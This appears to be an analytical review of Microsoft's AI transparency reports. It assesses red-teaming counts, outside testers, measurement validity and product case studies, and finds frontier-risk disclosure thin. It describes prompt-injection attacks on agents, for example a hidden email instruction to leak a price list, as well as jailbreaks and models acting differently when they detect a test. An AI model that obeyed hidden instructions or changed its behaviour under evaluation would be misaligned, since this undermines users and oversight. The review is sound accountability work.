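| Calendar 2024 for both | 67 | Over 1,300 | About 5.2% |
| 2025 for operations, July 2025 to June 2026 for cases | Over 100 | Nearly 2,500 | About 4% |
| Calendar 2025 for both, with cases estimated | Over 100 | About 2,000 to 2,100 | About 5% |

On matching dates, then, operations and cases probably grew at about the same pace. This is mildly reassuring about the Red Team's workload. But even the 5% is not a coverage rate, meaning the share of releases that the team tested, for several reasons:

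- One operation can matter to many cases. If the team tests a model and 40 product teams then use that model, the operation is relevant to 40 cases.
- Several operations can concern one case. The Phi developers sent models to the Red Team, trained them further on the failures it found, and repeated the cycle. Microsoft doesn't say whether each round counts as an operation.
- Many cases, such as those that only add a language, probably don't need the central team.
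- The count covers only the AI Red Team. It leaves out red teaming by product teams and outside firms.

A better calculation would use only the releases that Microsoft places in its highest risk category. If there were 80 of these and the Red Team tested 76, it would have covered 95% of them, even though 76 is only about 3% of 2,500. If there were 400, 76 tests would cover 19%. Either number is compatible with what Microsoft has published. The company already sorts products by risk when they enter review, so it should be able to work out the real figure.

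### Outside testers

The AI Red Team is independent of the product teams, but its members work for Microsoft. In 2024 Microsoft said it was building the capacity for third parties to lead testing of highly capable models before release. This testing would cover sensitive capabilities, including those related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

The same report has a good example of a published outside test, although it concerns false information rather than weapons. NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources, tried to get Microsoft Designer, an image generator, to illustrate false political stories. Microsoft named the tester and the product and published the number of images and the failure rate.

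The figures in the 2026 report are broader but tell readers less about each test:

| Outside group | Names given | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms | None | General AI risk and red teaming |
| Eight firms and government research institutes | No list | Severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes | Misuse, attempts to bypass safeguards, attacks on agents |
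| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Yes | Misuse, attempts to bypass safeguards, security and reliability of agents |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Yes | Overreliance and emotional dependence on chatbots |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Yes | Security of agents, safety in Southeast Asian languages, access to frontier models |
| External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) | 18 university labs, not named | Research on AI safety and security |

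The first two rows show that Microsoft has made some progress towards its 2024 promise. It now works with outside specialists, whose subjects include the two it mentioned then. However, the promise was about testing before release, and Microsoft doesn't say which models the ten firms or the eight specialist organizations tested, whether they tested them before release, or what they found.

The endnotes don't supply the missing information. The endnote for the eight organizations cites only Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework. The total number of outside testers is also uncertain. CAISI and AISI may be among the eight, and a firm with both kinds of expertise could be in both groups, so the ten and the eight may not add up to 18 separate organizations.

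Microsoft has a good reason to keep some details of this testing private. A detailed account of how a tester got weapons advice out of a model could help someone else do the same. That reason is much weaker for the name of the model or the date of the test. Some firms may have asked for confidentiality, but Microsoft could still say, for example, that one specialist firm tested a given model two months before release, without naming the firm.

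### The government agreements

Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating advanced AI, which is part of NIST. It also has a collaboration agreement with AISI, CAISI's British counterpart. The endnote for both agreements cites a Microsoft post from May 2026, only about four months before the report.

Under these agreements, evaluators with national security expertise can examine Microsoft's models and systems, try to misuse them or get past their safeguards, and give the company feedback. This could be valuable because government experts may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm doesn't, and they don't depend on Microsoft for their income.

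Microsoft describes what the evaluators "can help" do, but it doesn't name a model that either institute has tested under the agreements, or a finding that led to a change. The agreements are recent, so there may not have been much to report yet. The report also leaves open whether Microsoft must offer the institutes every new frontier model, whether it must wait for their results, and whether they may publish them.

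Part of the work is research on testing methods. Microsoft also has a cooperative research agreement with NIST, a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and a company. That agreement and the memorandum with CAISI are meant to improve tests that cover hidden malicious instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, and whether systems follow safety instructions when the stakes are high. The agreement with AISI has a research track on cybersecurity and the reliability of agents. Microsoft describes its agreements with Australia and Singapore as research partnerships, so they don't count as outside tests of its products.

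### The university alliance and the public challenge

In 2026, Microsoft started EXTRA, an alliance that gives unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft doesn't tie the money to a particular project, which is good for the researchers' independence but also suggests that the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products.

Microsoft plans to draw on the alliance for testing. In its chapter on measurement, it says that "going forward" it is building a network of researchers and regional specialists who can take part in red teaming. For now, the 18 labs are better evidence of research funding than of outside testing.

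Microsoft has been more open about a public contest, the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge. More than 800 participants tried to trick a simulated AI email assistant with instructions hidden in messages. They submitted over 200,000 attack prompts, which the organizers published as a dataset. Other researchers can inspect the attacks and try them on their own systems, which they can't do with the work of the ten firms. Because the assistant was simulated, the contest doesn't show how well a real Microsoft product would have resisted the attacks.

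### Problems with the usual test scores

Microsoft's own researchers have found that attack success rates, the obvious improvement on a count of operations, can mislead. According to Microsoft, its Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a research group that applies social science methods to AI testing, identified "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics. A measure is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. The center found similar problems in evaluations where one AI system grades another.

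The endnotes list a paper on each problem. The one on red teaming, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, concerns the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Two such rates may not be comparable if testers measure them differently. Suppose each attack prompt works on a model 10% of the time. A tester who tries every prompt once will report a success rate of about 10%. Another tester tries every prompt ten times and counts it as a success if it works at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a prompt fails all ten times is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the second tester will report about 65% for the same model.

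A product's failure rate depends just as much on the choice of attacks. In 2024 Microsoft trained its simulated attackers to write prompts that were better at exposing weaknesses. This improves the testing, but it also means the failure rate could rise from one year to the next even if the product hadn't changed.

The other paper is *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that more than one rating of the same answer can be reasonable. One person may consider a joke about a nationality hateful while another considers it mild. If a company checks its AI grader against a single human label for each answer, it may treat a reasonable rating as a mistake, or prefer a grader that shares one person's taste. Microsoft's measurement system also relies on an AI grader that the company checks against human labels, so this research is directly relevant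 to it.

When failures are rare, even small grading errors can distort the reported failure rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies, or 2%, are harmful. If the grader catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 harmless replies, which is about 20, it will report about 36 harmful replies. That is 3.6%, almost double the true rate. A company can correct for this if it knows how often its grader makes each kind of error, but an outsider can't work out the true rate from the 3.6% alone.

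Test results can also mislead because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt made the situation sound hypothetical or free of consequences. A test built from such prompts could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. If a model is instead more careful when it detects a test, the results could understate the danger.

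None of this makes the count of operations wrong, because the count doesn't measure safety. For the same reason, a 50% rise in operations can't show that Microsoft's products became safer or that its testers got better at finding failures.

Despite these problems, Microsoft could still usefully publish success rates if it reported which attacks the testers used, how many times they tried each one, who or what graded the replies, and how often the grader was wrong. Microsoft already offers customers a tool that could help. ASSERT, an open-source program it released in June 2026, turns written rules for an AI system into tests and keeps versions of the test data and scoring method so that an auditor can rerun the same test. The 2026 report doesn't include such a repeatable test for any of Microsoft's own products.

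## Case studies of individual products

The case studies are the only part of the reports in which Microsoft follows one product from a list of its risks, through testing, to release. Most figures in the reports are totals for the whole company, so they don't show what Microsoft found when it tested a particular product.

Some of the earlier case studies include results. The table covers the cases in the chapters on building and releasing AI.

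| Report | Product | Risks named | Tests | Results in numbers | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Designer, an image generator | Misleading images about politics, elections and world affairs | Prompts written by NewsGuard, repeated after fixes | 12% of 275 images problematic; 3.6% after fixes | In use; safeguards improved |
| 2024 | Copilot Studio, for building chatbots | Answers that the sources don't support | Tests of answers and citations | Pass rate up from 88.6% to 95.7%; citation accuracy from 85% to 90% | Released in 2023 |
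| 2024 | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | Faulty code, code the developer didn't intend, no gain in productivity | Tests for insecure code and harmful content; studies of developers | Productivity and satisfaction only | Released |
| 2024 | Copilot for Security | Offensive or malicious material shown to analysts | Checks by specialists | None | Phased release |
| 2025 | Phi language models | Harmful content, guesses about personal traits | Red teaming, simulated conversations, public benchmarks | Harmful content down 75% on average (Phi-3); guesses from voice down from 27% to 0.4% (Phi-4) | Released from April 2024 |
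| 2025 | Web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Too little control over customers' data | Customer feedback | None | New setting in November 2024 |
| 2025 | Copilot Voice | Imitation of a person's voice, spoken attacks | Internal and outside red teams, simulated conversations | None | Released in October 2024 |
| 2025 | Smart Impression, for radiologists | Drafts that don't match the findings | Automated tests, review by radiologists, trial on 40,000 reports | Half of drafts accepted unchanged; almost three quarters with minor edits at most | Available across the US |
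| 2026 | MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 | Explicit violence, nudity, child safety | Hostile prompts, public benchmark, manual review | None | Fall 2025 and spring 2026 |
| 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Attacks on the agent, harmful content, inaccuracy | Custom evaluations | None | Limited in March 2026, general in June |
| 2026 | Copilot Health | Poor sources, missing context | Automated tests, review by clinicians, red teaming | None | Selected US adults from May 2026 |

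Three of the four case studies in the 2024 report and two of the four in the 2025 report include numbers relevant to a named risk, although the numbers for GitHub Copilot concern only the risk that it wouldn't make developers more productive. None of the three product case studies printed in the 2026 report includes numbers relevant to a named risk.

### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

The longest case study of 2026 covers two models that generate images from text. People can use MAI-Image-2 in Bing Image Creator, and customers can build it into their own applications through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers.

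The development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. The list is short for an image generator. It leaves out fake pictures of real people and misleading political images, although Microsoft had devoted much of its 2024 case study on Designer to the political images. The teams may have tested for both, since later checks on Foundry covered "other disallowed content", but Microsoft reports no results for them.

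As a first safeguard, the teams filtered the training data to remove material such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery, so that the models would be less likely to learn to depict it realistically. This helps even if a user gets around the other safeguards. But a model may still combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what injuries look like. Microsoft doesn't say how many images it removed or how many harmful ones it may have missed.

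The teams then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. They tested the model without any outside safeguards. Some hostile prompts produced harmful images, especially "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.
2. They turned on filters that check both the user's prompt and the finished image. A "prompt enhancer", which rewrites the request before the model receives it, added some protection.
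3. They ran Microsoft's own sets of hostile prompts with the filters on, examined the doubtful images, and added more detectors.
4. They tested the improved safeguards on a public benchmarking platform, which Microsoft doesn't name.
5. They reviewed child safety separately and made the system stricter.

Testing the bare model first is useful because it lets a team measure how much each safeguard adds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hostile prompts produce a harmful image from the bare model, 20 do so with the filters on, and eight do so after the team adds more detectors. The filters then reduced the number of harmful images by 180, and the detectors reduced it by another 12.

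Microsoft does not publish any such series. At each stage it uses words where a reader would expect a rate:

| Stage | Microsoft's words | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | "a limited set of harmful or misaligned outputs" | Share of hostile prompts that produced a harmful image |
| Filters on | "strong baseline performance" | Share of harmful images blocked |
| Internal hostile prompts | "a small subset that warranted closer review" | Number of doubtful images, and the total |
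| Public benchmark | "blocked additional images" | Score before and after the new detectors |
| Child safety | "some false positives" | Share of harmless requests blocked |
| Manual review of MAI-Image-2 | "only a very small number of images" | Number of potentially harmful images |

The child-safety step is the most informative part of the case because it includes a trade-off. The reviewers found that the model could add children to a picture when the user hadn't asked for them, for example in response to a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team adjusted the sensitivity threshold to reduce images of children in general, and those that could place them in a worrying situation.

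A filter of this kind typically gives each image a risk score and blocks those above a set level. Suppose it checks 10,000 images, of which 20 are a concern. At one setting, it might block 14 of the 20, along with 50 harmless images. A stricter setting might block 19 of the 20 but also 400 harmless images, so more users would lose harmless pictures, perhaps of a child's birthday party.

Microsoft accepted the extra false positives because the risk was serious, a choice most people would probably agree with. Without the two rates, though, outsiders can't tell how much safety the company gained for the harmless images it gave up.

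MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. Microsoft also tested it on a platform it had built for its image products after launching MAI-Image-1. People reviewed more than 2,000 images from private benchmarking and considered a few potentially harmful, but according to Microsoft these were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualized or exploitative content involving children, and the team rated the model's risk as "low".

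The review of 2,000 images is useful evidence against common failures, but it can't rule out rare ones. If reviewers find no clearly unsafe image in a random sample of 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. In a service that made a million images, that rate would mean about 1,500 unsafe ones. The real uncertainty is greater, because benchmark prompts are not a random sample of what people ask for.

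Microsoft also does not say how many potentially harmful images it counted as a "very small number". Two images would be 0.1% of the sample, and 20 would be 1%. It does not say how many times it tried to produce exploitative images of children, either. Blocking every attempt would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work after 10,000 attempts than after ten.

Further testing showed that the doubtful images appeared sporadically, which Microsoft took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable weakness. An attacker can't easily exploit a random failure, but ordinary users can still run into it, and it may be harder to fix than one with a clear cause.

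Microsoft added more safeguards before release. For Foundry, it ran central evaluations, then added further filters and stricter rules for images of children. For consumer applications, teams added tools that assess the user's request, instructions that steer the model towards caution, and AI "image judges" that check the finished picture. Assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint, but Microsoft doesn't say what result would have delayed the launch.

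### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork carries out office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. It went through Sensitive Use review because it can act on the user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified its main risks as harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, jailbreaks, and cross-prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent reads).

The product team tested all of these with custom evaluations. Microsoft sums up the results as "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance, but doesn't say what it compared them with. The baseline could be an earlier version, the same agent without safeguards, or other companies' agents. The description would fit an agent that stopped 60% of attacks where an earlier version stopped 40%, or one that went from 98% to 99%.

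The account of Cowork's safeguards is more specific. Cowork can access only the data and functions the user already has permission to use. It warns the user about suspected injection attempts, and it refuses requests to evaluate an employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It also marks its output as AI-assisted.

The most important safeguard is probably the rule that Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. For example, a manager's instruction to read the week's emails from suppliers and reply to each one could count as permission to send the replies. If one email contained a hidden instruction to attach a confidential price list and Cowork didn't notice the attack, the reply might go out before the manager saw it.

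The exception makes sense because an assistant that asks before every email would save little time, and users who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. But it also makes the missing test result more important. Elsewhere in the 2026 report, Microsoft describes the approval rule for "sensitive actions" without mentioning the exception.

Cowork was available through Microsoft's early-access program for two to three months before its general release in June 2026. Microsoft says this helped the team find real-world problems but doesn't name any.

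### Copilot Health

In Copilot Health, people can ask health questions and add their medical records and data from wearable devices. Its Sensitive Use review focused on the risks that the product might rely on poor sources or answer before it has enough information about the user.

Microsoft explains the risk of missing context with the example of a user who asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long flight. Long periods of sitting raise the risk of a blood clot, so a general answer about sore muscles could be correct for most people but dangerous for this user. The team therefore designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, about details such as how long a symptom has lasted. The team also used a published framework from the National Academy of Medicine to judge the credibility of sources, and added answers written by Harvard Health for more than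 500 common conditions and treatments.

Over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries took part in evaluations, as did members of the public. The team also used large-scale automated tests that clinicians helped design, and red teaming for unusual cases. The number of clinicians describes the testing process, but Microsoft doesn't report how many answers they rated, how many they considered unsafe, or how often they disagreed with one another.

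The team could measure the calf-pain problem fairly easily by writing 500 conversations in which the user leaves out an important fact and counting how often Copilot Health asks for it. If the team published that rate, readers would learn more about the safeguard from it than from the number of clinicians.

Microsoft released the product cautiously in May 2026, opening it only to selected US users aged 18 and over because its user research before release had covered that group. Most of the case studies don't show research limiting a launch in this way.

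### Designer and the NewsGuard test

Microsoft published a failure rate in its 2024 case study on Designer, but not in the one on MAI-Image. Of the 275 images made from NewsGuard's prompts about false stories, 33 (12%) contained problematic content.

Microsoft then improved the safeguards and tested again, using the prompts that had previously led to problematic images. It reported that only 3.6% of the new images were problematic. The figure has two possible meanings:

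- If it is a share of the images from the repeated prompts, the improvements fixed more than 96% of the earlier failures.
- If it is a share of the original 275 images, 10 images were still problematic. The improvements then fixed about 70% of the 33 failures.

Microsoft's wording fits the higher success rate better, but the arithmetic is slight evidence for the lower one, because 10 out of 275 is 3.6% and no whole number out of 33 gives that percentage. This evidence is inconclusive, however, since Microsoft may have made several images from each prompt.

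Either way, repeating the failed prompts shows only that Microsoft fixed those particular failures. A filter that blocked the exact phrases NewsGuard used would do well on the repeat test but might miss the same story in different words. A fresh set of prompts from NewsGuard would have been a better test.

Readers can raise these objections only because Microsoft published the numbers and the method. The company also published an unflattering failure rate for an image generator without giving attackers instructions for causing those failures. This weakens any security argument for omitting all the rates from the MAI-Image case two years later.

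### The Phi models

In its 2025 case study on the Phi models, Microsoft reports that several rounds of red teaming and retraining reduced harmful content from the Phi-3 models by 75% on average. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how much harmful content remained. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 5%, for example, or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

The result for Phi-4's voice feature is clearer. Testers checked whether the model would guess sensitive facts about speakers from their voices, mostly their personality or where they came from. It did so in 27% of test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when the team added a system message (a standing instruction that accompanies each conversation) telling the model not to make such guesses.

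Microsoft gives both rates and identifies what changed between them, so readers can see what the safeguard achieved and where it is limited. Microsoft released the model openly, so a developer can run it without the system message, and the rate might then return to about 27%.

The case also reports other weaknesses. Phi-3.5 sometimes refused a harmful request in English when the user had written in another language, and Phi-4 was more likely to give undesirable answers when testers used persuasion, particularly in French and Italian. The case gives no rates for these findings, but developers can use them to decide what to test before building on the models. The MAI-Image case has little that developers could use this way.

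### Numbers about productivity

Some of the most precise figures in the case studies have little to do with safety. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft cited research on 450 developers at Accenture, 90% of whom reported writing better code with the tool. This was relevant because the team had listed a failure to improve productivity among the product's risks. The team had also listed faulty code as a risk and tested for insecure code, but Microsoft published no rate for either.

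The same is true of the four cases in the 2026 report on AI that Microsoft uses in its own business. GitHub Copilot appears again, and the report cites earlier studies in which developers completed certain tasks 55% faster. In human resources, staff who used Copilot handled 20% more cases, and 72% of advisors used it each month. An internal assistant answers more than 1,000 licensing questions a week.

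Microsoft says it built the licensing assistant to maintain high standards of accuracy, but doesn't give its error rate. If 2% of the answers were wrong, employees would receive about 20 wrong answers a week, some of which could reach customers. The assistant links to the relevant contract clauses so employees can check its answers, but Microsoft doesn't report how often they do.

### Where the cards come in

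Test results can also appear outside the annual reports, in Microsoft's application cards and in its model cards for individual models. In 2023 Microsoft promised that its documentation for each foundation model would summarize red-teaming results, so a short case study could reasonably leave the details to the card.

The Phi case study summarizes the test results, giving a few important rates and referring readers to the model cards and technical reports for more detail. The Copilot Cowork case study leaves out attack results. Microsoft describes the application card as a guide to capabilities, intended uses, limitations and good practice, so the card may not include those results either.

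The MAI-Image case study doesn't direct readers to a model card for the rates it leaves out. Microsoft mentions the card for MAI-Image-1 elsewhere in the report, as an example of compliance with the EU's code of practice, and lists it in the endnotes. One endnote labeled as the data summary for MAI-Image-1 links to a document about Phi-4, although an earlier endnote has a link for the right product. The endnote for the newer model names the card for MAI-Image-2e, an "efficient" version, but the case study is about MAI-Image-2, and test results for one version may not apply to the other.

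Microsoft could fix this by ending each case study with the main failure rate from the card, the date of the test and a link to the card. These two or three lines would let readers check the company's summary against its own documentation.

### How Microsoft chose the cases

All eleven cases in the table, across 2024, 2025 and 2026, ended in at least a limited release or, for products already in use, in improvements. The four internal applications are also in use. None of these cases concerns a product that Microsoft withheld, withdrew or postponed because of a test result.

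Microsoft presents the cases as illustrations of its process, and they serve that purpose well. They show teams changing products in response to what they found, as with the child-safety threshold and Phi-4's system message. They also disclose the drawbacks of some choices, such as the image generator blocking harmless pictures, which a company interested only in advertising would probably leave out.

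The product case studies can't show how Microsoft's pre-release reviews usually turn out. In 2026 the company published seven, three in the report and four online, compared with nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in pre-release review. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so all seven could be good examples even if reviewers handled many other products badly. A random sample of seven would give readers a rough idea of normal practice.

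The review process is most likely to look successful for products that reached release. If a team found a serious flaw and abandoned its product, the review may have worked very well, but the case wouldn't appear among these examples. The selection could therefore leave out some of Microsoft's best decisions as well as its worst.

Microsoft might not want to name a product it never announced, especially one it was building for a customer. It could still describe the type of product, the test it failed and the decision that followed. It could also ask an outside group to pick two or three Sensitive Use cases at random each year, and publish what happened to them with confidential details removed.

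## What the reports say about frontier risk

Frontier risk is the risk that highly capable models cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological or cyber weapons or by acting beyond their operators' control. About 3% to 4% of the text in Microsoft's transparency reports covers this subject. Three to five times as much covers everyday harms, which come from ordinary use or misuse of AI products. The passages on frontier risk describe policies, partnerships and research, but none includes a test result for a dangerous capability of a named model.

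### Counting the passages

A word search for "frontier" would give a misleading total. Microsoft also uses the word for the early-access program in which customers first tried Copilot Cowork, for one of its research labs, and for new product features such as memory. This count therefore goes by subject:

- **Frontier risk:** weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of control that highly capable models make possible, and the policies, tests and organizations that deal with such models.
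- **Everyday harms:** harmful or deceptive images, fraud, health advice, AI companionship, elections, and poor performance in less widely used languages.
- **Neither:** ordinary product security, general content filters, faulty code, and controls on agents where Microsoft doesn't mention loss of control.

| Edition | Pages counted | Words in those pages | Frontier risk | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
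| 2024 | 3–36 | About 13,000 | About 530 (4%) | About 1,600 (12%) |
| 2025 | 3–23 | About 6,300 | About 190 (3%) | About 800 (12%) |
| 2026 | 4–57 | About 21,500 | About 800 (4%) | About 4,000 (19%) |

These shares are estimates and could be off by about a percentage point. The 2025 row covers only the opening pages and most of the chapter on building AI, not the whole edition. The frontier share was about the same in 2024 and 2026, while the share for everyday harms rose. About half of the 2026 total for everyday harms comes from two case studies, on the MAI-Image models and Copilot Health.

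The hardest decision in the count was whether to include the controls on agents. Microsoft devotes about 3,000 words of the 2026 edition to identifying, limiting and monitoring agents. These controls help stop an agent from doing things nobody asked for, so they could count as work on loss of control. Including them would raise the frontier share to between 15% and 20%. The count excludes them because most deal with ordinary failures, such as an agent choosing the wrong tool or obeying an instruction hidden in an email.

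These are the passages behind the frontier figures:

| Edition | Page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | Security for highly capable models |
| 2024 | 9 | Planned outside tests on biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| 2024 | 17 | OpenAI's preparedness framework |
| 2024 | 30 | Frontier models and the Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | 9 | Origin and purpose of the Frontier Governance Framework |
| 2025 | 15 | Tools for cybersecurity exercises |
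| 2026 | 7, 10 | Updated approach to frontier risk; loss of control |
| 2026 | 11–13 | Advanced cyber misuse, Project Glasswing, industry guidelines |
| 2026 | 19–21 | The framework and its 2026 update |
| 2026 | 24–25 | Offensive cyber and biology tests; specialist and government testers |
| 2026 | 30 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
| 2026 | 37 | Reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
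| 2026 | 47–49 | Models that detect tests, access to frontier models, biosafety grants, shared practices |

### Plans and partnerships in 2024

The most specific passage in the first edition describes a plan for outside experts to test highly capable models for abilities related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Microsoft also described how it protects models from theft. It encrypts the weights of pre-trained models in storage and in transit. Where it runs highly capable proprietary models, it adds strong identity and access controls, watches for threats from inside and outside the company, and simulates the routes an attacker might take. Theft matters for frontier risk because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without Microsoft's filters. Microsoft doesn't name the models that get the stricter protection, so readers can't tell how capable a model must be to qualify.

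The 2024 report did not include a policy on dangerous capabilities. In a short account of its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft named OpenAI's preparedness framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, as part of the foundation for safe deployment. Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models to its cloud customers but had not yet published its own frontier policy.

Nearly three quarters of the frontier text in this edition comes from one page on frontier models and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft founded with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The forum's four priorities are safety research, best practices, information sharing, and applications that address problems such as climate change and global health. The page mentions "risks of harm" but doesn't name any. The 4% share for 2024 therefore overstates the coverage of frontier risk. Without this page, it would be about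 1%.

### The Frontier Governance Framework in 2025

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, four months before its second transparency report. The framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Microsoft and 15 other AI organizations made in May 2024 with the support of several governments. These are separate from the White House commitments of 2023.

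Microsoft described the framework as a way to watch for new model capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and to assess and reduce those risks so that the company can deploy models securely. Microsoft presented the framework among new policies for model development that also helped it prepare for the EU AI Act.

A policy like this depends on thresholds that set in advance which test results would put a model in a more dangerous group and what the company would then do. For example, a model that explains textbook biology probably needs no special treatment, while one that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen does. The 2025 report has about 180 words on the framework. It doesn't list the capabilities Microsoft tracks or any risk levels, and it gives no example of a model Microsoft assessed.

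The framework was only four months old, too new to have a long record of assessments. But Microsoft could have reported whether any of the AI Red Team's 67 operations in 2024 covered the capabilities in the framework.

In 2024 the team started using Inspect and Vivaria for cybersecurity exercises. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built Vivaria. Testers can use such tools to give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, let it run commands, and record whether it succeeds. A success rate on these tasks would be an outcome figure for frontier risk, but Microsoft gave none in its account of the exercises.

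### What changed in the 2026 framework

Microsoft updated the framework in early 2026. It now covers how the company tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is roughly a model's ability to use deception to change what people believe or do.

Microsoft describes the framework update in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On page 10, it lists the update among its responses to more capable agents and says it changed the framework "to address loss of control risks". On page 21, it says the update "clarifies" how the company tracks these capabilities and that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

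Both statements could be true if Microsoft's teams were already assessing models for loss of control and manipulation before 2026 and the update made that practice public. This is the more likely explanation, because Microsoft says it was clarifying how it tracks these risks, which implies that it already tracked them. If the teams weren't assessing these risks, the updated framework did little to address them, because it changed no operational policy.

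Outsiders could check Microsoft's account on page 21 by comparing an assessment from before the update with one from after it. The account would be accurate if both covered loss of control. The 2026 report includes neither assessment, so readers know that the written policy is more detailed but not whether it changed how any model was tested.

Microsoft also connected the framework to its rebuilt Responsible AI Standard. The framework remains a separate policy, but following the Standard's requirements for models should lead a team to the framework's expectations. A team is therefore less likely to finish its ordinary review without noticing that the frontier rules apply.

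Microsoft's framework still leaves a gap between testing models and controlling agents, because it is defined in terms of what advanced models can do, while a model's tools and permissions also affect the risk. In the case of loss of control, a model that can do little by itself in a chat window could do much more with access to a company's servers, a memory that lasts for weeks and permission to start other agents.

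Microsoft deals with this partly through the controls that the count leaves out. Its updated security rules cover reliable ways to shut a system down, and administrators can block an agent or revoke its access. These controls could limit the damage even if a test had missed a dangerous ability. They would help less if the agent had already copied data elsewhere or taken another irreversible action.

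### What Microsoft promises to publish

Microsoft says the updated framework includes new disclosures about its red teaming and its risk modeling, or working out step by step how a capability could lead to harm. It also has more information on how the company monitors frontier models, works with outside evaluators, and handles internal reporting and accountability. These additions describe Microsoft's methods, but not how any model performed when assessed.

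Microsoft promised in 2023 to summarize red-team findings in the documentation for individual models, so the annual report can omit them without breaking that promise.

However, an annual report is the natural place to bring the results together. Readers who want to know how many models Microsoft assessed under the framework last year, or whether any came close to a dangerous level, would otherwise have to find and check each model's documents. They also couldn't be sure they had found every model, because the 2026 report doesn't list the models the framework applied to.

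Over the past year, Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to cover concerns about AI. A safe way to report concerns could matter for frontier risk because employees may see a worrying test result long before outsiders do. The report doesn't describe the new rules or give the number of AI concerns that employees raised.

### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is the best test of how much the annual report reveals about a capable model, because Microsoft built this reasoning model itself and can't leave disclosure about it to OpenAI.

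Microsoft describes the model in a box of about 110 words inside the roughly 1,400-word case study on MAI-Image. The development teams identified a wider range of risks than they had for the image models, including harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse. Microsoft first offered the model to selected customers in a private preview, then tested it more broadly and opened a public preview in August 2026.

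| What a reader would want to know | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|
| Whether the framework applied to the model | Nothing |
| Which dangerous capabilities the teams considered | Cyber misuse and unspecified "agentic risks" |
| Whether they tested for help with biological or chemical weapons | Nothing |
| The capability level they assigned | None |
| Test scores | None |
| Safeguards they added because of the tests | None |
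| How Microsoft released it | Private preview, then public preview |

The term "agentic risks" might include loss of control, or it might cover only mistakes the model could make when using other software. The word "included" introduces the list of risks, so the teams may also have considered others, such as biological weapons. These are reasonable guesses, but the box gives no evidence to favor any of them.

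Microsoft calls MAI-Thinking-1 "medium-sized", which might mean that it didn't consider the model capable enough to fall under the framework. But size is only a rough guide to capability, since better training can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one. If Microsoft tested the model and found it well below any dangerous level, it could have said so in a sentence, which would be good news for the company and wouldn't help attackers.

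The private preview is a sensible precaution against ordinary failures because a small group of customers can find bugs before millions of people run into them. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, since the customers Microsoft selects are unlikely to try to design a weapon. A preview without serious incidents wouldn't rule out that the model could help someone design one.

The report's links don't lead to a fuller safety account either. The name MAI-Thinking-1 links to a launch announcement. Microsoft put four further case studies online, including one on Fara-7B, a very small model for operating a computer, but none on MAI-Thinking-1. When Microsoft discusses its model documentation, it gives MAI-Image-1, MAI-Image-2 and Phi-4-Reasoning as examples. MAI-Thinking-1 may have a model card, but the report doesn't point to one.

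The timing may explain part of this, since the public preview opened only about a month before the report came out and a full case study takes time to prepare. But the teams must have finished at least some tests before they released the preview, so Microsoft could have included the main results.

### Cyber and biological risks

In 2026, Microsoft explains cyberattacks more clearly than any other frontier risk. More capable models and agents can help attackers find serious software flaws faster and write code to exploit them. Microsoft acknowledges that this could lead to major attacks, including on critical infrastructure.

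The same skill is useful for defense, because a company can use a model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. Microsoft has joined Project Glasswing, an effort to protect software around the world as AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, and its Defender security product includes a scanning system in which several AI models work together. Cyber risk is difficult to manage with a simple ban, because a model that refused every question about software flaws would be of little use to the people fixing them.

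Microsoft expanded its central tests over the past year, with particular emphasis on offensive cyber. It also contributes to the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines on managing advanced cyber risks. This shows outsiders that the company takes the subject seriously. But even for this risk, which it explains best, Microsoft doesn't publish how often any of its models completed an attack in a test.

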